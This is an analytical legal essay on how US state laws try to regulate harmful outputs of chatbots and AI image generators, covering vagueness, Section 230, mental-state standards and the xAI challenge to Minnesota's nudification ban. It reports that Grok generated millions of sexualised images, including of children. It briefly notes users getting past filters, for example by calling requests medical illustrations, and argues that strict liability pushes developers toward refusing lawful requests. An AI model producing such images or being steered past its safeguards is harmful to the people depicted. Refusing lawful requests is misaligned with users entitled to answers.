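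Three further rules relied on "best interests". A business could not profile children by default, collect or share data it did not need, or reuse data for a new purpose unless an exception applied. The exception at issue in each rule allowed the practice if the business could demonstrate "a compelling reason" that it was in the best interests of children. California urged the judges to read "best interests" as it is used in custody, guardianship and delinquency cases.

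Borrowing a tested phrase is normally good drafting, and defenders of free speech recommend it for fraud and defamation. It failed here because family courts have never defined "best interests" in a way that a statute could copy. California courts reject bright-line rules in custody cases and decide each case on its facts, but a business setting one policy in advance for every child has no individual facts to consider.

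A libel must be a false statement of fact, and a developer can apply that rule to a sentence without knowing anything about the reader's family. By contrast, a law requiring a chatbot to answer minors "in their best interests" would leave the developer to guess whether a frank answer about contraception serves a 15-year-old it knows only through a chat. Parents and judges would disagree about that child even after hearing all the facts.

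The California ruling also suggests that even if a state persuades a court to treat a chatbot as a product, it must still explain what it means by harm. The trial judge found that the data and dark-pattern rules probably did not violate the First Amendment, but both courts blocked them anyway for vagueness. The ruling does not settle the point, because the Ninth Circuit recited the stricter vagueness standard that applies when speech is involved and did not decide whether the rules would have passed the looser standard for ordinary business regulation.

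### Texas HB 18 and content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" harm

Texas described the content as well as the harm. Under HB 18, also called the SCOPE Act, a social media service must "develop and implement a strategy to prevent" users it knows to be minors from seeing certain material. One category, "harmful material", takes its definition from the state penal code's provision on material that is obscene for minors. The rest is content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" any of four groups of harms:

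- suicide, self-harm or eating disorders;
- substance abuse;
- stalking, bullying or harassment;
- grooming, trafficking, child pornography or other sexual exploitation or abuse.

The attorney general can bring an enforcement action, and parents of an affected child can ask a court for a declaration or an order. Two technology trade groups sued, and a second case was brought by a group of students, a 16-year-old, an advertising agency and Brandon Closson, who posts about living with bipolar disorder. The trial court blocked the filtering duty in August 2024, just before it took effect, and again in the second case in February 2025. Each time it held that the duty failed strict scrutiny and was vague.

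Closson's posts illustrate the vagueness problem. In one, he uses a comic video of a gorilla drinking beer to describe a last drinking bout before he gave up alcohol, and to warn others against drinking like that. An official or a cautious filter could classify it as glorifying substance abuse, while a doctor might call it prevention. The 16-year-old worried about songs that mention self-harm. The words "promotes" and "glorifies" refer to a message and a tone, so whoever enforces the law has to interpret each work.

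The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, ruled in July 2026 without deciding whether the trial court was right about any of this. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, Judge Dana Douglas (2026) first held that the students, Closson and the other individual plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge the duty because they had not shown enough risk of injury to sue. The law bound the platforms, and she found it speculative that a platform would remove these particular posts, noting that Closson's plainly offered helpful advice. YouTube had submitted a statement that it might have to hide everything mentioning self-harm from known minors, but she did not consider what a company "may" do good enough evidence of what it would do.

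Texas can use this to argue that an ordinary reader can tell advice from glorification, but the support is limited because the judge was deciding who could sue, not whether the words gave fair notice.

Her court then blocked the duty in the trade groups' case on another ground, a federal statute that overrides conflicting state law, so no appeals court has ruled on the trial court's view that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" is vague.

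### Section 230 and text that a model writes

The federal statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". A website is therefore generally not liable for a libel in a user's post, although a newspaper can be liable for one in a reader's letter that it prints.

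Texas argued that HB 18 created a duty to have a strategy, which a platform could violate before anyone suffered harm, and that this differed from holding platforms liable for posts. Douglas rejected the distinction. She asked whether the duty would necessarily require a company to monitor, alter or remove other people's content, and a filtering duty does. If the distinction held, she reasoned, states could rewrite the lawsuits that Section 230 forbids as statutory obligations.

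Judge James Ho dissented from this part of the ruling. He drew on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's arrangement of posts as the platform's own expression, and on the Third Circuit's decision against TikTok in *Anderson*. Ho argued that if choosing what to show a child is the platform's own speech, then a law about those choices does not punish the platform for anyone else's speech. The majority answered that a decision about other people's posts can have both First Amendment protection and Section 230 immunity. Brooks had rejected the *Anderson* argument for much the same reason.

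That disagreement is about arranging posts that users have written, whereas a chatbot's reply usually isn't written by a third party. Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". A developer trains the model, sets its instructions and runs the system that composes the reply, so the developer appears to be at least partly responsible. On that reading, the reply is not information from "another" provider, and the immunity does not apply.

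In *NetChoice v. Griffin*, which did not involve a chatbot, Brooks wrote that Section 230 does not protect a platform's own posts, or filters that alter a user's appearance, because the platform supplies that content. A chatbot is similar in that it produces new text from a user's question, much as a beauty filter produces a new picture from a user's photograph.

The phrase "in whole or in part" makes it hard for a developer to argue that the information really comes from others, whether the user who wrote the prompt or the people who wrote the training data, because sharing responsibility does not remove the developer's own. The argument is better where a system passes on words that it did not compose. A chatbot that searches the web and quotes a forum post word for word resembles a search engine, and a court might well extend the immunity to the quotation but not to the chatbot's summary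 of it. A company also makes it harder to claim that somebody else provided a model's replies when it insists that they express its own editorial decisions, as CDT and EFF argue on developers' behalf.

If this reading is right, an output duty avoids the obstacle that stopped Texas, but a court would then have to decide the constitutional questions that the Fifth Circuit left open. Drafters can improve their chances by limiting the duty to text, images or sound that the system generates. Because many social networks now include chatbots, a clause about everything a "service" displays would again cover users' posts and risk the same result as in Texas.

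### The states' best replies

Arkansas has appealed. MediaPost's *Arkansas Petitions To Reinstate Restrictions On Social Media Algorithms* reports the main arguments of Tim Griffin, the state's attorney general: that Act 901 regulates conduct, such as autoplaying videos; that Brooks looked at only a few applications of the addiction rule; and that NetChoice has no standing to sue for its members.

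The complaint about too few applications is serious, because the Ninth Circuit lifted most of the California injunction over the same kind of gap. But Brooks did examine the act's reach, and he listed several applications that were probably lawful. Arkansas's own two examples were a notification method, which he thought was probably protected speech, and a Snapchat filter that encouraged fast driving, which the act did not cover. Winning this argument might also leave the vagueness ruling in place, as it did in the California case.

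A companion law, Act 900, gives the state a better reply because it depends on the company's purpose, not on how users react. It forbids practices designed "to evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors. In its *Response in Opposition to Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Arkansas argued that platforms know which of their practices they designed to addict children, so they cannot claim not to understand the ban. This answers much of Brooks's objection to section 1502, because a company can know its own aims even if it cannot predict how a user will respond.

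Brooks nevertheless blocked Act 900 in April 2026, partly for vagueness. The Arkansas Attorney General's *Defendants-Appellants' Opening Brief* (2026) argues that the ban's specific requirement of intent overrides a general provision imposing strict liability. The state's need to argue this on appeal suggests poor drafting, since one sentence in the act could have settled it. The Eighth Circuit has combined the appeal with two others, and MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026) reported a new NetChoice filing against the state's laws on 20 October.

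States can also argue that negligence law already holds companies liable for injuries they should have foreseen, so "should have known" should be clear enough for makers of algorithms too. But speech gets more protection than ordinary products, and the remedies differ. A negligent company pays the person it injured and may keep selling the product, whereas section 1502 ordered platforms to stop using the feature for everyone. A law that only allowed injured users to claim damages would be closer to negligence law, and a court that accepted the product view might find it clear enough.

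Judge Ho defended Texas's HB 18 on similar grounds. He wrote that the law required reasonable steps and did not hold platforms liable merely because bad content slipped through, just as a parent has not necessarily failed whenever a child misbehaves. This reasoning soundly answers the concern that one bad reply among millions would break the law. But it leaves unclear which posts the reasonable steps should target, and Ho would have asked the Texas Supreme Court to clarify what the act means.

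States have done much better with laws about access. In 2026 a divided Sixth Circuit revived an Ohio law requiring parental consent before children under 16 open social media accounts, according to Law360's *Split 6th Circ. Revives Ohio's Social Media Age Limit Law*. The Eleventh Circuit sided with Florida, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*, and with Georgia, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law Restricting Under-16-Year-Old Social Media* (2026). Legislators passed these laws because they feared harm to children, but the duty depends on a user's age and a parent's consent. A company therefore knows what it must check, even if checking age is expensive.

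Harm can still be useful inside a duty that identifies the output in some other way. An invented clause might read:

> A developer is liable to a user if its system gives the user instructions for suicide after the user has told the system that he or she intends to die, and the user suffers injury by following them.

The injury requirement narrows this duty, because the developer is liable only if someone follows the instructions and comes to harm. The clause specifies the reply it covers and the warning that must come before it, so the developer does not have to work out which replies might upset which people. The props maker and the novelist can still get an answer. However, the clause is content-based and would need to pass strict scrutiny if replies are speech, and it makes even the most careful developer liable when a safeguard fails.

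## What must the developer have known or intended?

The clause about suicide instructions would catch some careful developers. A drafter who wants to spare them can add a state-of-mind requirement. The state or the injured user would then also have to prove what the developer knew, intended or ignored.

Lawyers rank the options from strict liability, the easiest to prove, to intent, the hardest. Legislatures have used all of them. The negligence wording below comes from Arkansas's Act 901. The other phrases come from four laws: Minnesota's HF 1606, a 2026 ban on "nudification" tools, which make people in photographs appear nude; California's AB 2839, a 2024 law on election deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings); the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, on intimate images published without consent; and Texas's HB 149, a 2025 law on AI systems. Suppose an image generator has turned a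 photograph of a real woman in a coat into a realistic nude picture of her.

| Standard | What the state must prove about the developer | Statutory phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Only that its system produced the picture | "must not allow a user to access, download, or use" (Minnesota) |
| Negligence | A careful developer would have foreseen the picture and prevented it | "should have known through the exercise of reasonable care" (Arkansas) |
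| Recklessness | It was aware of a substantial risk and disregarded it | "reckless disregard for the truth" (California) |
| Knowledge | It knew what it was doing or what would result | "knowingly publish" (federal) |
| Intent | It built the system for that purpose | "with the sole intent of producing" (Texas) |

The difference between negligence and recklessness matters most in speech cases. A negligent developer missed a risk that a careful one would have noticed, while a reckless developer noticed the risk and proceeded anyway.

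### Why speech law usually asks for more than carelessness

*Smith v. California* concerned a bookseller convicted without proof that he knew what was in a book. The city could point out that sellers of bad food are often liable even if they didn't know it was bad. Justice Brennan answered that the Constitution does not protect the sale of food. Excessive caution by a bookseller also keeps lawful books from the public, while the same caution by a grocer only makes the food purer. The Court did not say how much a bookseller must know, but it did say that prosecutors need no eyewitness who saw him reading the book, because the circumstances may show that he knew its contents.

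*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) came closer to setting a minimum. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and opened new accounts when she blocked him. Some messages suggested that he was watching her, and one told her to die. Colorado convicted him by proving only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state also had to prove recklessness, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that she would take his messages as threats of violence.

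Justice Kagan accepted that true threats are unprotected, but she worried that people whose speech comes close to a threat may keep quiet for fear that a jury will misread them. Requiring a state of mind gives them some room for error. She declined to require knowledge or intent because too many people who send real threats would then escape liability. Justice Barrett dissented, pointing out that private people can win libel suits by proving only negligence.

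Barrett's example comes from *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), which let states choose the standard for libel of private people as long as they required some fault. Plaintiffs could recover actual losses by proving negligence, but had to prove knowledge or recklessness to get presumed or punitive damages. The Court later relaxed that damages rule for speech about purely private matters. Negligence can therefore be enough in some civil suits, and *Counterman*, a criminal case, does not rule that out. Strict liability has much less support.

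An AI developer resembles the bookseller more than Counterman, because it did not choose the words and usually does not know who will read them. But the bookseller could have read the book before selling it, whereas a developer cannot inspect a reply before the system has composed it. Strict liability would therefore push the developer harder than the bookseller towards blocking whole subjects. A defender of strict liability can answer that software can screen every reply in a fraction of a second, which no bookseller could do with his stock.

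### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

HF 1606, the Minnesota Legislature's *An act relating to commerce; prohibiting access to nudification technology*, tests these arguments because it holds the company that supplies the tool strictly liable. Anyone who owns or controls a website, application or other service must not "allow a user" to use it to nudify an image or video, or do so on a user's behalf. To nudify is to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that person.

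The ban does not apply if the tool requires the user's own technical skill, which the act defines as substantial artistic or technological judgement by a human creator. It therefore does not cover someone who uses their own skill with photo-editing software, or the company that sold the software. The attorney general may seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages.

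The act does not require the company to know about the image, to have been careless or to have wanted such images. It has no safe harbour for a company that blocks most attempts. It also makes no exception for images of people who agreed to them, so a woman who uses an AI tool to alter her own photograph could expose the tool's maker to the penalty.

xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool creates and edits pictures, sued Minnesota attorney general Keith Ellison in July 2026. It argued that the act was an overbroad, content-based ban. The state's brief lists its objections: the act covers pictures that contain no nudity, makes no exception for political, medical, artistic or scientific uses, bans consensual images, and chills companies that already forbid nudification and enforce their rules. xAI also argued that Minnesota could rely on existing laws against people who spread fake intimate images. In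 a passage of its filing quoted by Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), the company said it had "no practical choice but to restrict" image editing once the act took effect.

Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar, thought xAI had strong arguments. In an interview for MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), he described the act as basically strict liability, since a provider could face the penalty even if it had tried to stop the use. He thought the missing consent requirement was probably the most important defect. He also noted that "intimate part" includes the inner thigh, which extends the strict liability to more pictures.

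Kosseff still gave Minnesota better odds than California had with its election deepfake law, much of which a court blocked in 2025. Minnesota was regulating intimate images rather than political speech. California's law required malice, defined as knowledge or reckless disregard, but that demanding requirement did not save it because it reached too much political speech.

### Minnesota's defence

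The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), mostly tried to avoid the question of fault. It argued that the act regulates a tool, that offering a tool is not speech by xAI, and that users can speak for themselves. If a court agreed, *Smith* would not apply, and strict liability would be as ordinary as it is for a defective ladder. The state pointed out that xAI calls Grok Imagine a "tool" and a "product", and can switch off its image-editing features selectively.

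Companies can switch a feature off, which is a good answer to the complaint that they cannot comply. But a company that removes photo editing to stop nudification also removes lawful uses. The state's comparison with lock picks is also incomplete, because the act identifies the forbidden use by what the resulting picture shows.

The state addressed strict liability itself in one paragraph. It cited xAI's report that in 2026 the company had suspended about 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that there had been 244 arrests. The state concluded that xAI knows how to "identify and quantify" illegal uses and cannot pretend otherwise. These figures are evidence that xAI knew of the problem, and might help Minnesota win under a statute that required knowledge. They do not justify a statute that imposes the same penalty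 on a developer without that knowledge. They also came from the company's own detection work, which a legislature should want companies to do.

The state borrowed its best practical argument from *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software. When millions of people misuse a product, suing each of them may be futile, and the only workable remedy may be to sue the distributor. Lawmakers heard testimony that more than half of the victims of such images do not know who made them. But the U.S. Supreme Court's rule in that case applies to a distributor that promotes its product for copyright infringement, and the Court sent the claim against Grokster back to the lower courts. The case therefore supports suing the toolmaker only when there is proof of intent.

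Minnesota could have offered a narrower reading of "allow" in its law. The word can mean to permit something knowingly, as when a landlord allows tenants to keep dogs, or merely to fail to prevent it. The state reminded the judge that courts must consider a limiting interpretation proposed by the officials who enforce a law, but it proposed none for "allow" in its answer on strict liability. The legislature could also have defined the word in one line of the statute.

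The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota backed an earlier version of the bill in February. By August it said that the final bill did not strike the right balance between free speech and remedies for victims, according to a statement that Techdirt reproduces.

### From the trial court to the Eighth Circuit

xAI sued on 27 July and asked for an emergency order two days later. The act was due to take effect on 1 August, and the governor had signed it in early May. In a short order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) refused to act before the deadline because such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate".

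Judge Donovan Frank refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September for the same main reason. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes him as writing that xAI would have moved faster if it had genuinely feared irreparable harm. He also thought the public interest favoured the state. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later.

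Frank's focus on delay had support in the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota. Earlier in 2026, that court had upheld the denial of an injunction against the state's election-deepfake law in *Kohls v. Ellison*, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The state also cited *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026), a First Amendment case in which the Eighth Circuit reversed an injunction solely because the plaintiffs had not proved irreparable harm.

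xAI appealed at once. Frank declined to suspend the act during the appeal, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*. The Eighth Circuit then suspended it on 2 October, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), relying on CBS Minnesota, describes the order as a single sentence with no reasons.

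Courts usually weigh a party's chance of success before they suspend a law during an appeal, so the order is a good sign for xAI. It is also hard to reconcile with Frank's view that the company faced no irreparable harm. But the judges may have been troubled by the missing consent requirement, the breadth of "intimate part", the strict liability or some combination, so the order can't be cited as support for any one of these objections. The appeal was still open on 4 November, when Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, treated it as one that may settle what state of mind AI companies must have to be liable. The same court also has the Arkansas appeals over Act 901's "should have known" standard and Act 900's requirement of intent.

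### The Minnesota law that survived

Minnesota had a better model in its 2016 law making it a crime to spread private sexual images of someone without consent. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld that law in *State v. Casillas* (2020). Michael Casillas had used his former girlfriend's passwords to get into her accounts, found a video of her having sex with another man, and sent it to 44 people.

| | Private-images law | HF 1606 |
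|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The person who spreads the image | The company or person that controls the tool |
| Forbidden act | Spreading an image to others | Letting a user make one, even if nobody else sees it |
| Intent | The defendant must spread the image intentionally | None required |
| Consent | The person did not consent, and the defendant knew or reasonably should have known that | Irrelevant |
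| Privacy | The defendant knew or should have known that the person expected the image to stay private | Irrelevant, though the original image must not show the body part |
| Exemptions | Reporting crimes, medical care, research, public or commercial settings, matters of public interest and others | Tools that require technical skill |
| Maximum penalty | Three years in prison in aggravated cases | $500,000 for each use, as a civil penalty |

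The court treated the images as protected speech, applied strict scrutiny, and upheld the law because the legislature had narrowed it, including by requiring intentional dissemination and the absence of consent and by listing exemptions. Minnesota's brief in the xAI case misreads *Casillas* when it cites the decision to show that such images are "constitutionally unprotected". The error matters because a legislature has fairly wide latitude to regulate unprotected speech, but to regulate these images it needed the limits that HF 1606 leaves out. Techdirt makes the same criticism, calling the decision a roadmap that the legislature ignored.

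HF 1606 has some advantages that the comparison doesn't show. The act carries no prison sentence, and it addresses a harm that starts earlier, since the state argues that a woman is injured when a stranger's software digitally undresses her, before anyone shares the picture. A court could accept that argument and still ask why the act ignores her consent. The state answered that a consenting adult can simply take a nude photograph, but that answer is weak for a patient who wants to see the likely result of surgery or an artist working from her own portrait.

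The older law also shows that a statute can require different states of mind for different facts. The defendant must intend to spread the image but need only be negligent about consent. A legislature could likewise require that a toolmaker know a feature undresses real people but be only negligent about whether they consented. A company that asks for confirmation of consent, and has no reason to doubt the answer, would then not be liable. The state's brief cites a study in which fewer than half of "nudify" apps asked about consent.

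### Intent in Texas and knowledge in Congress

Texas chose the most demanding intent standard. HB 149 forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, violence or crime. It also forbids making or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. A company is not liable just because someone else used its system in a forbidden way.

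The intent requirement makes HB 149 much easier to defend than HF 1606. A company knows its own purposes, and someone who sets out to encourage a crime has less claim to breathing space than someone who makes a mistake. But the Texas law would not cover a chatbot that coaches a suicidal user against its developer's instructions. It also would not cover a general image generator whose safeguards repeatedly fail, because the generator has other uses. Some nudification apps advertise with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want", which is strong evidence of intent, but the developer of an app that also offers new hairstyles could argue that undressing people was not its *sole* purpose. The law would have covered that app if it had said "with the intent".

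Congress chose a knowledge standard in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent. The publication must also be meant to cause harm or actually cause it. The offense covers AI forgeries that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture, and excludes matters of public concern. Separate provisions protect minors.

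Since May 2026, the act has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request identifies the image for the company, just as written notice under the earlier defamation clause gives the developer knowledge of one false statement.

The federal act is a poor substitute for a duty on developers, because a company whose system returns a picture only to the user who asked for it has arguably not published anything. xAI cited the act as a less restrictive alternative, and Minnesota answered that someone must find the image before anyone can report it. The objection is fair, since many fakes circulate where the victim will never look, and it explains why Minnesota wanted to regulate the tool. But a duty on developers can also require knowledge.

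### What a company knows when it knows the rate

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million responses a day, and one in a million contains a forbidden image. At the Minnesota maximum of $500,000 for each of those 100 violations, the developer could owe $50 million a day, or more than $18 billion a year.

Better engineering would reduce the developer's liability but not eliminate it. To expect only one violation a year, the developer would need an error rate of one in 36.5 billion. Testing could not establish such a rate. If each response has probability *p* of being forbidden, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. The developer would therefore need about 110 billion tests without a failure to be 95% confident, which equals three years of the system's traffic. Real users are also harder to predict than test questions, because some try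 to defeat the safeguards.

It is much easier for the developer to block more. Suppose a stricter filter would stop 90 of the 100 forbidden images but also refuse one lawful request in every thousand. It would refuse about 100,000 lawful requests a day to prevent 90 violations. Under strict liability, the filter would save the developer up to $45 million a day in penalties, and the refusals would carry no penalty. This is the bookseller's incentive from *Smith*, and it becomes stronger as the product grows.

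Requiring knowledge may not solve the problem, because the word has two possible meanings here. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, a person knows a result will occur if he is practically certain that his conduct will cause it. The developer in the example is practically certain that its model will produce forbidden images tomorrow, since the chance of a day without one is about 4 in 10^44. On this reading, it knowingly violates the law 100 times a day, and the knowledge requirement amounts to strict liability. A small company with the same model and 1,000 responses a day would expect one such image about every 1,000 days. It could truthfully say that it expected none tomorrow, although its product is no safer.

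On the other reading, the developer must know about the particular image. Courts have tended to prefer this reading when users misuse a service. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that platforms had not knowingly helped with a particular attack just because they knew that the Islamic State used their services. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit held that YouTube would lose its copyright safe harbour only if it knew of specific infringing clips, even though its employees had estimated that most of its streams contained copyrighted material. Users supplied the content in both cases, whereas an AI system makes the image itself, so a court might expect more of the developer.

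Requiring knowledge of the particular image would protect a company that never looks. No employee sees most replies, so the company would usually learn of the image from a complaint, after the injury. The requirement would also give companies a reason to stop monitoring, because finding an image would give them knowledge of it. Courts limit this tactic through wilful blindness, which treats a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. But a firm that decides not to pay for monitoring can usually give an innocent reason.

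A recklessness standard deals better with the rate at which forbidden images get through. The developer is plainly aware that some will, so the dispute is about whether it disregarded a risk that it had no good reason to run. A jury would consider how high the rate was, what precautions the company took and what lawful uses a stricter filter would have blocked. That is close to the inquiry in a negligence case, with the added safeguard that the company must have been aware of the risk. The standard's weakness is that a developer cannot tell in advance whether a jury will forgive one forbidden image in a million or only one in a hundred million.

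### Drafting for a known rate

A legislature could settle that uncertainty by setting a maximum rate in the law, such as one forbidden image per million requests on a published test. A large company could feasibly demonstrate compliance by running about three million test requests without producing a forbidden image. But the rule would allow 100 victims a day in the example above, and a company could train its system to do well on the test without making it safer in actual use.

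A better solution lies between the overall rate and the single image. Failures often have a common cause, such as a particular phrasing that gets past the filter or a new feature that nobody tested with photographs of real people. A company can know about that fault without having seen every picture it produces. An invented clause might read:

> If a developer knows that a particular feature or method of prompting causes its system to produce images described in section 1, the developer shall take reasonable measures to correct the fault within ten days. Knowing that the system sometimes produces such images is not, by itself, knowing of a fault. A developer that deliberately avoids learning of a fault is treated as knowing of it. Each day the developer fails to take reasonable measures is one violation, regardless of how many images the system produces.

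Suppose the developer's monitoring shows that 80 of the 100 daily images come from one trick, in which users describe the picture as a medical illustration. The developer has ten days to deal with the trick. If it does nothing, it then commits one violation a day, and the penalty of $500,000 a day is still large enough to matter. The other 20 images have no known common cause, so they create no liability under this clause, and the developer has no reason to refuse every medical request in order to eliminate them.

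Such a clause would also have covered the events that helped bring about HF 1606. Researchers estimated that Grok produced about three million photorealistic sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children, in the first 11 days after a new editing feature appeared. Not all of these would meet Minnesota's definition. But a company could hardly claim for long that it did not know about a fault on that scale, so the state did not need strict liability to act against it. Nor did it need strict liability for apps that advertise undressing, because their owners know what the feature does.

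This clause leaves out people injured by the scattered 20 and by the first ten days of a new fault. A legislature could give them a separate claim for their actual losses if the developer was negligent, and reserve penalties and punitive damages for developers that knew, following the division in *Gertz* between compensation and punishment. HF 1606 allows treble damages, punitive damages and the $500,000 penalty even when the developer was not at fault.

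The clause is weak because it requires action only from companies that find faults. The ban on deliberate ignorance helps in extreme cases, but a duty to test on a published schedule, as in procedural laws, would do more. The clause also leaves a court to decide what "reasonable measures" are, though with a known fault and a deadline the phrase leaves much less room for doubt than it does in a general duty of care. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from section 1, because a developer that knows which feature is producing the pictures still has to know which pictures are forbidden.

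## How much lawful speech may a list of forbidden outputs catch?

A list of forbidden outputs can be clear and still cover lawful speech. "A realistic fake video of a candidate" and "instructions for making a nerve agent" are both much clearer than "harmful output", but such descriptions can still cover satire, fiction or chemistry homework. Federal judges have ruled against lists of forbidden election deepfakes in California, Hawaii and Montana, each time because the list caught too much lawful speech. The main federal law on bomb-making instructions has lasted since 1999, but it depends on what the speaker intended or knew, a test that is hard to apply to a chatbot.

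### California's list of election deepfakes

Christopher Kohls used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody of her 2024 presidential campaign. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* recounts that Elon Musk reposted the video on X, and Governor Gavin Newsom replied that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal". Newsom signed AB 2839 that September, and Kohls sued.

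The law covered audio or visual media that someone had intentionally made or altered digitally so that a reasonable person would mistake it for an authentic record. It banned maliciously distributing such media if it showed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened and was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. A similar ban covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were reasonably likely to undermine confidence in the result. The state and anyone who received the media could sue, and recipients could claim damages even from people who had only reposted it.

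Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California provisionally blocked the law in October 2024. In his final ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta*, in August 2025, he held that the whole act violated the First Amendment and was also vague. His order protects only the plaintiffs from enforcement: Kohls, the satirical website the Babylon Bee and another humorist.

AB 2839 was content-based because it applied only to media about candidates and elections. Mendez thought it also discriminated by viewpoint. A fake video of a candidate rescuing a drowning child would have been lawful, but a fake video of the same candidate kicking a dog would not. The act also treated speakers differently by letting candidates post labelled fakes of themselves and broadcasters run labelled fakes.

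California compared AB 2839 to defamation and fraud law. Mendez answered that defamation law remedies an injury, while AB 2839 punished media that might cause one, and that harm to "electoral prospects" goes beyond harm to reputation. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed as a result. Only the person defamed can sue for defamation, but AB 2839 let almost everyone who saw the video sue, which Mendez thought would invite malicious lawsuits.

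The judge accepted that the state had a compelling interest. Its evidence included the robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. But California had not shown that less restrictive measures would fail. It already had laws on defamation, privacy and copyright. It could have limited the ban to falsehoods that actually caused voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or to provably false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also have allowed only candidates harmed by such falsehoods to sue. Drafters can use these suggestions as a rough guide to what might survive a challenge.

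California also asked the court to weigh the law's applications, as *Moody v. NetChoice* requires. Mendez relied instead on *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that permissible applications cannot save a law that discriminates by viewpoint. A challenger to such a law therefore doesn't need the survey of applications that NetChoice failed to supply in its case about California's design code. By covering only damaging fakes, California lost the weighing requirement, which is the best procedural protection a broad statute has.

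The act described fakes fairly precisely, but its phrase about electoral prospects made it vague. Mendez imagined an AI video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might please her supporters and repel other voters, so whether it harms her depends on who watches it. At the hearing, California's lawyer took no position on whether the act covered the Harris parody that had started the lawsuit. A list therefore has the same uncertainty as a harm standard if each item depends on a predicted effect.

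### Hawaii and Montana

Other states varied the wording, without much success:

| | California AB 2839 | Hawaii Act 191 | Montana SB 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Media "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate or confidence in the result | A "risk" of harming a candidate or changing votes | None, but the maker must intend to injure a reputation or deceive a voter |
| Distributor's state of mind | Malice | Recklessness | "Knew or should have known" it was a deepfake |
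| Who may distribute a labelled fake | Candidates depicting themselves, broadcasters and satirists | Anyone | Anyone |
| Ruling | Struck down, August 2025 | Struck down, January 2026 | Preliminary injunction, September 2026 |

Hawaii's law was narrower than California's in that it covered only advertisements supporting or opposing a candidate or ballot question. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park held that it still failed strict scrutiny and was vague. Speakers had to estimate a risk that nobody could quantify, and officials could judge the same risk according to their own politics. Requiring recklessness did not cure the vagueness, because a speaker must know what the risk is before consciously disregarding it.

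Montana's case began with mailers from Accountability in State Government, a political committee run by Dan Bartel, a former Republican state legislator. The mailers used AI to show candidates carrying pride flags and wearing pronoun badges, as a comment on how they had voted. Another mailer showed a candidate at a petrol pump that poured out dollar bills and charged "Arm" and "Leg", according to Bartel's lawyers, Monforton and Schulman (2026), in *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Three candidates filed complaints with the state's Commissioner of Political Practices.

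In the 60 days before voting starts, the Montana law covers AI-generated media that depicts a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation" of either "or otherwise deceive a voter", as quoted in MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A complaint can lead to civil penalties and criminal charges, and a candidate can sue for up to $10,000 without proving any loss.

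This wording singles out criticism. An unflattering picture is covered if its maker means to damage a reputation, which is the ordinary purpose of a negative advertisement, while a flattering one is covered only if its maker means to deceive voters. The word "otherwise" suggests the drafters had deceptive attacks in mind. If so, they could have required an intent to deceive in every case and left reputation out.

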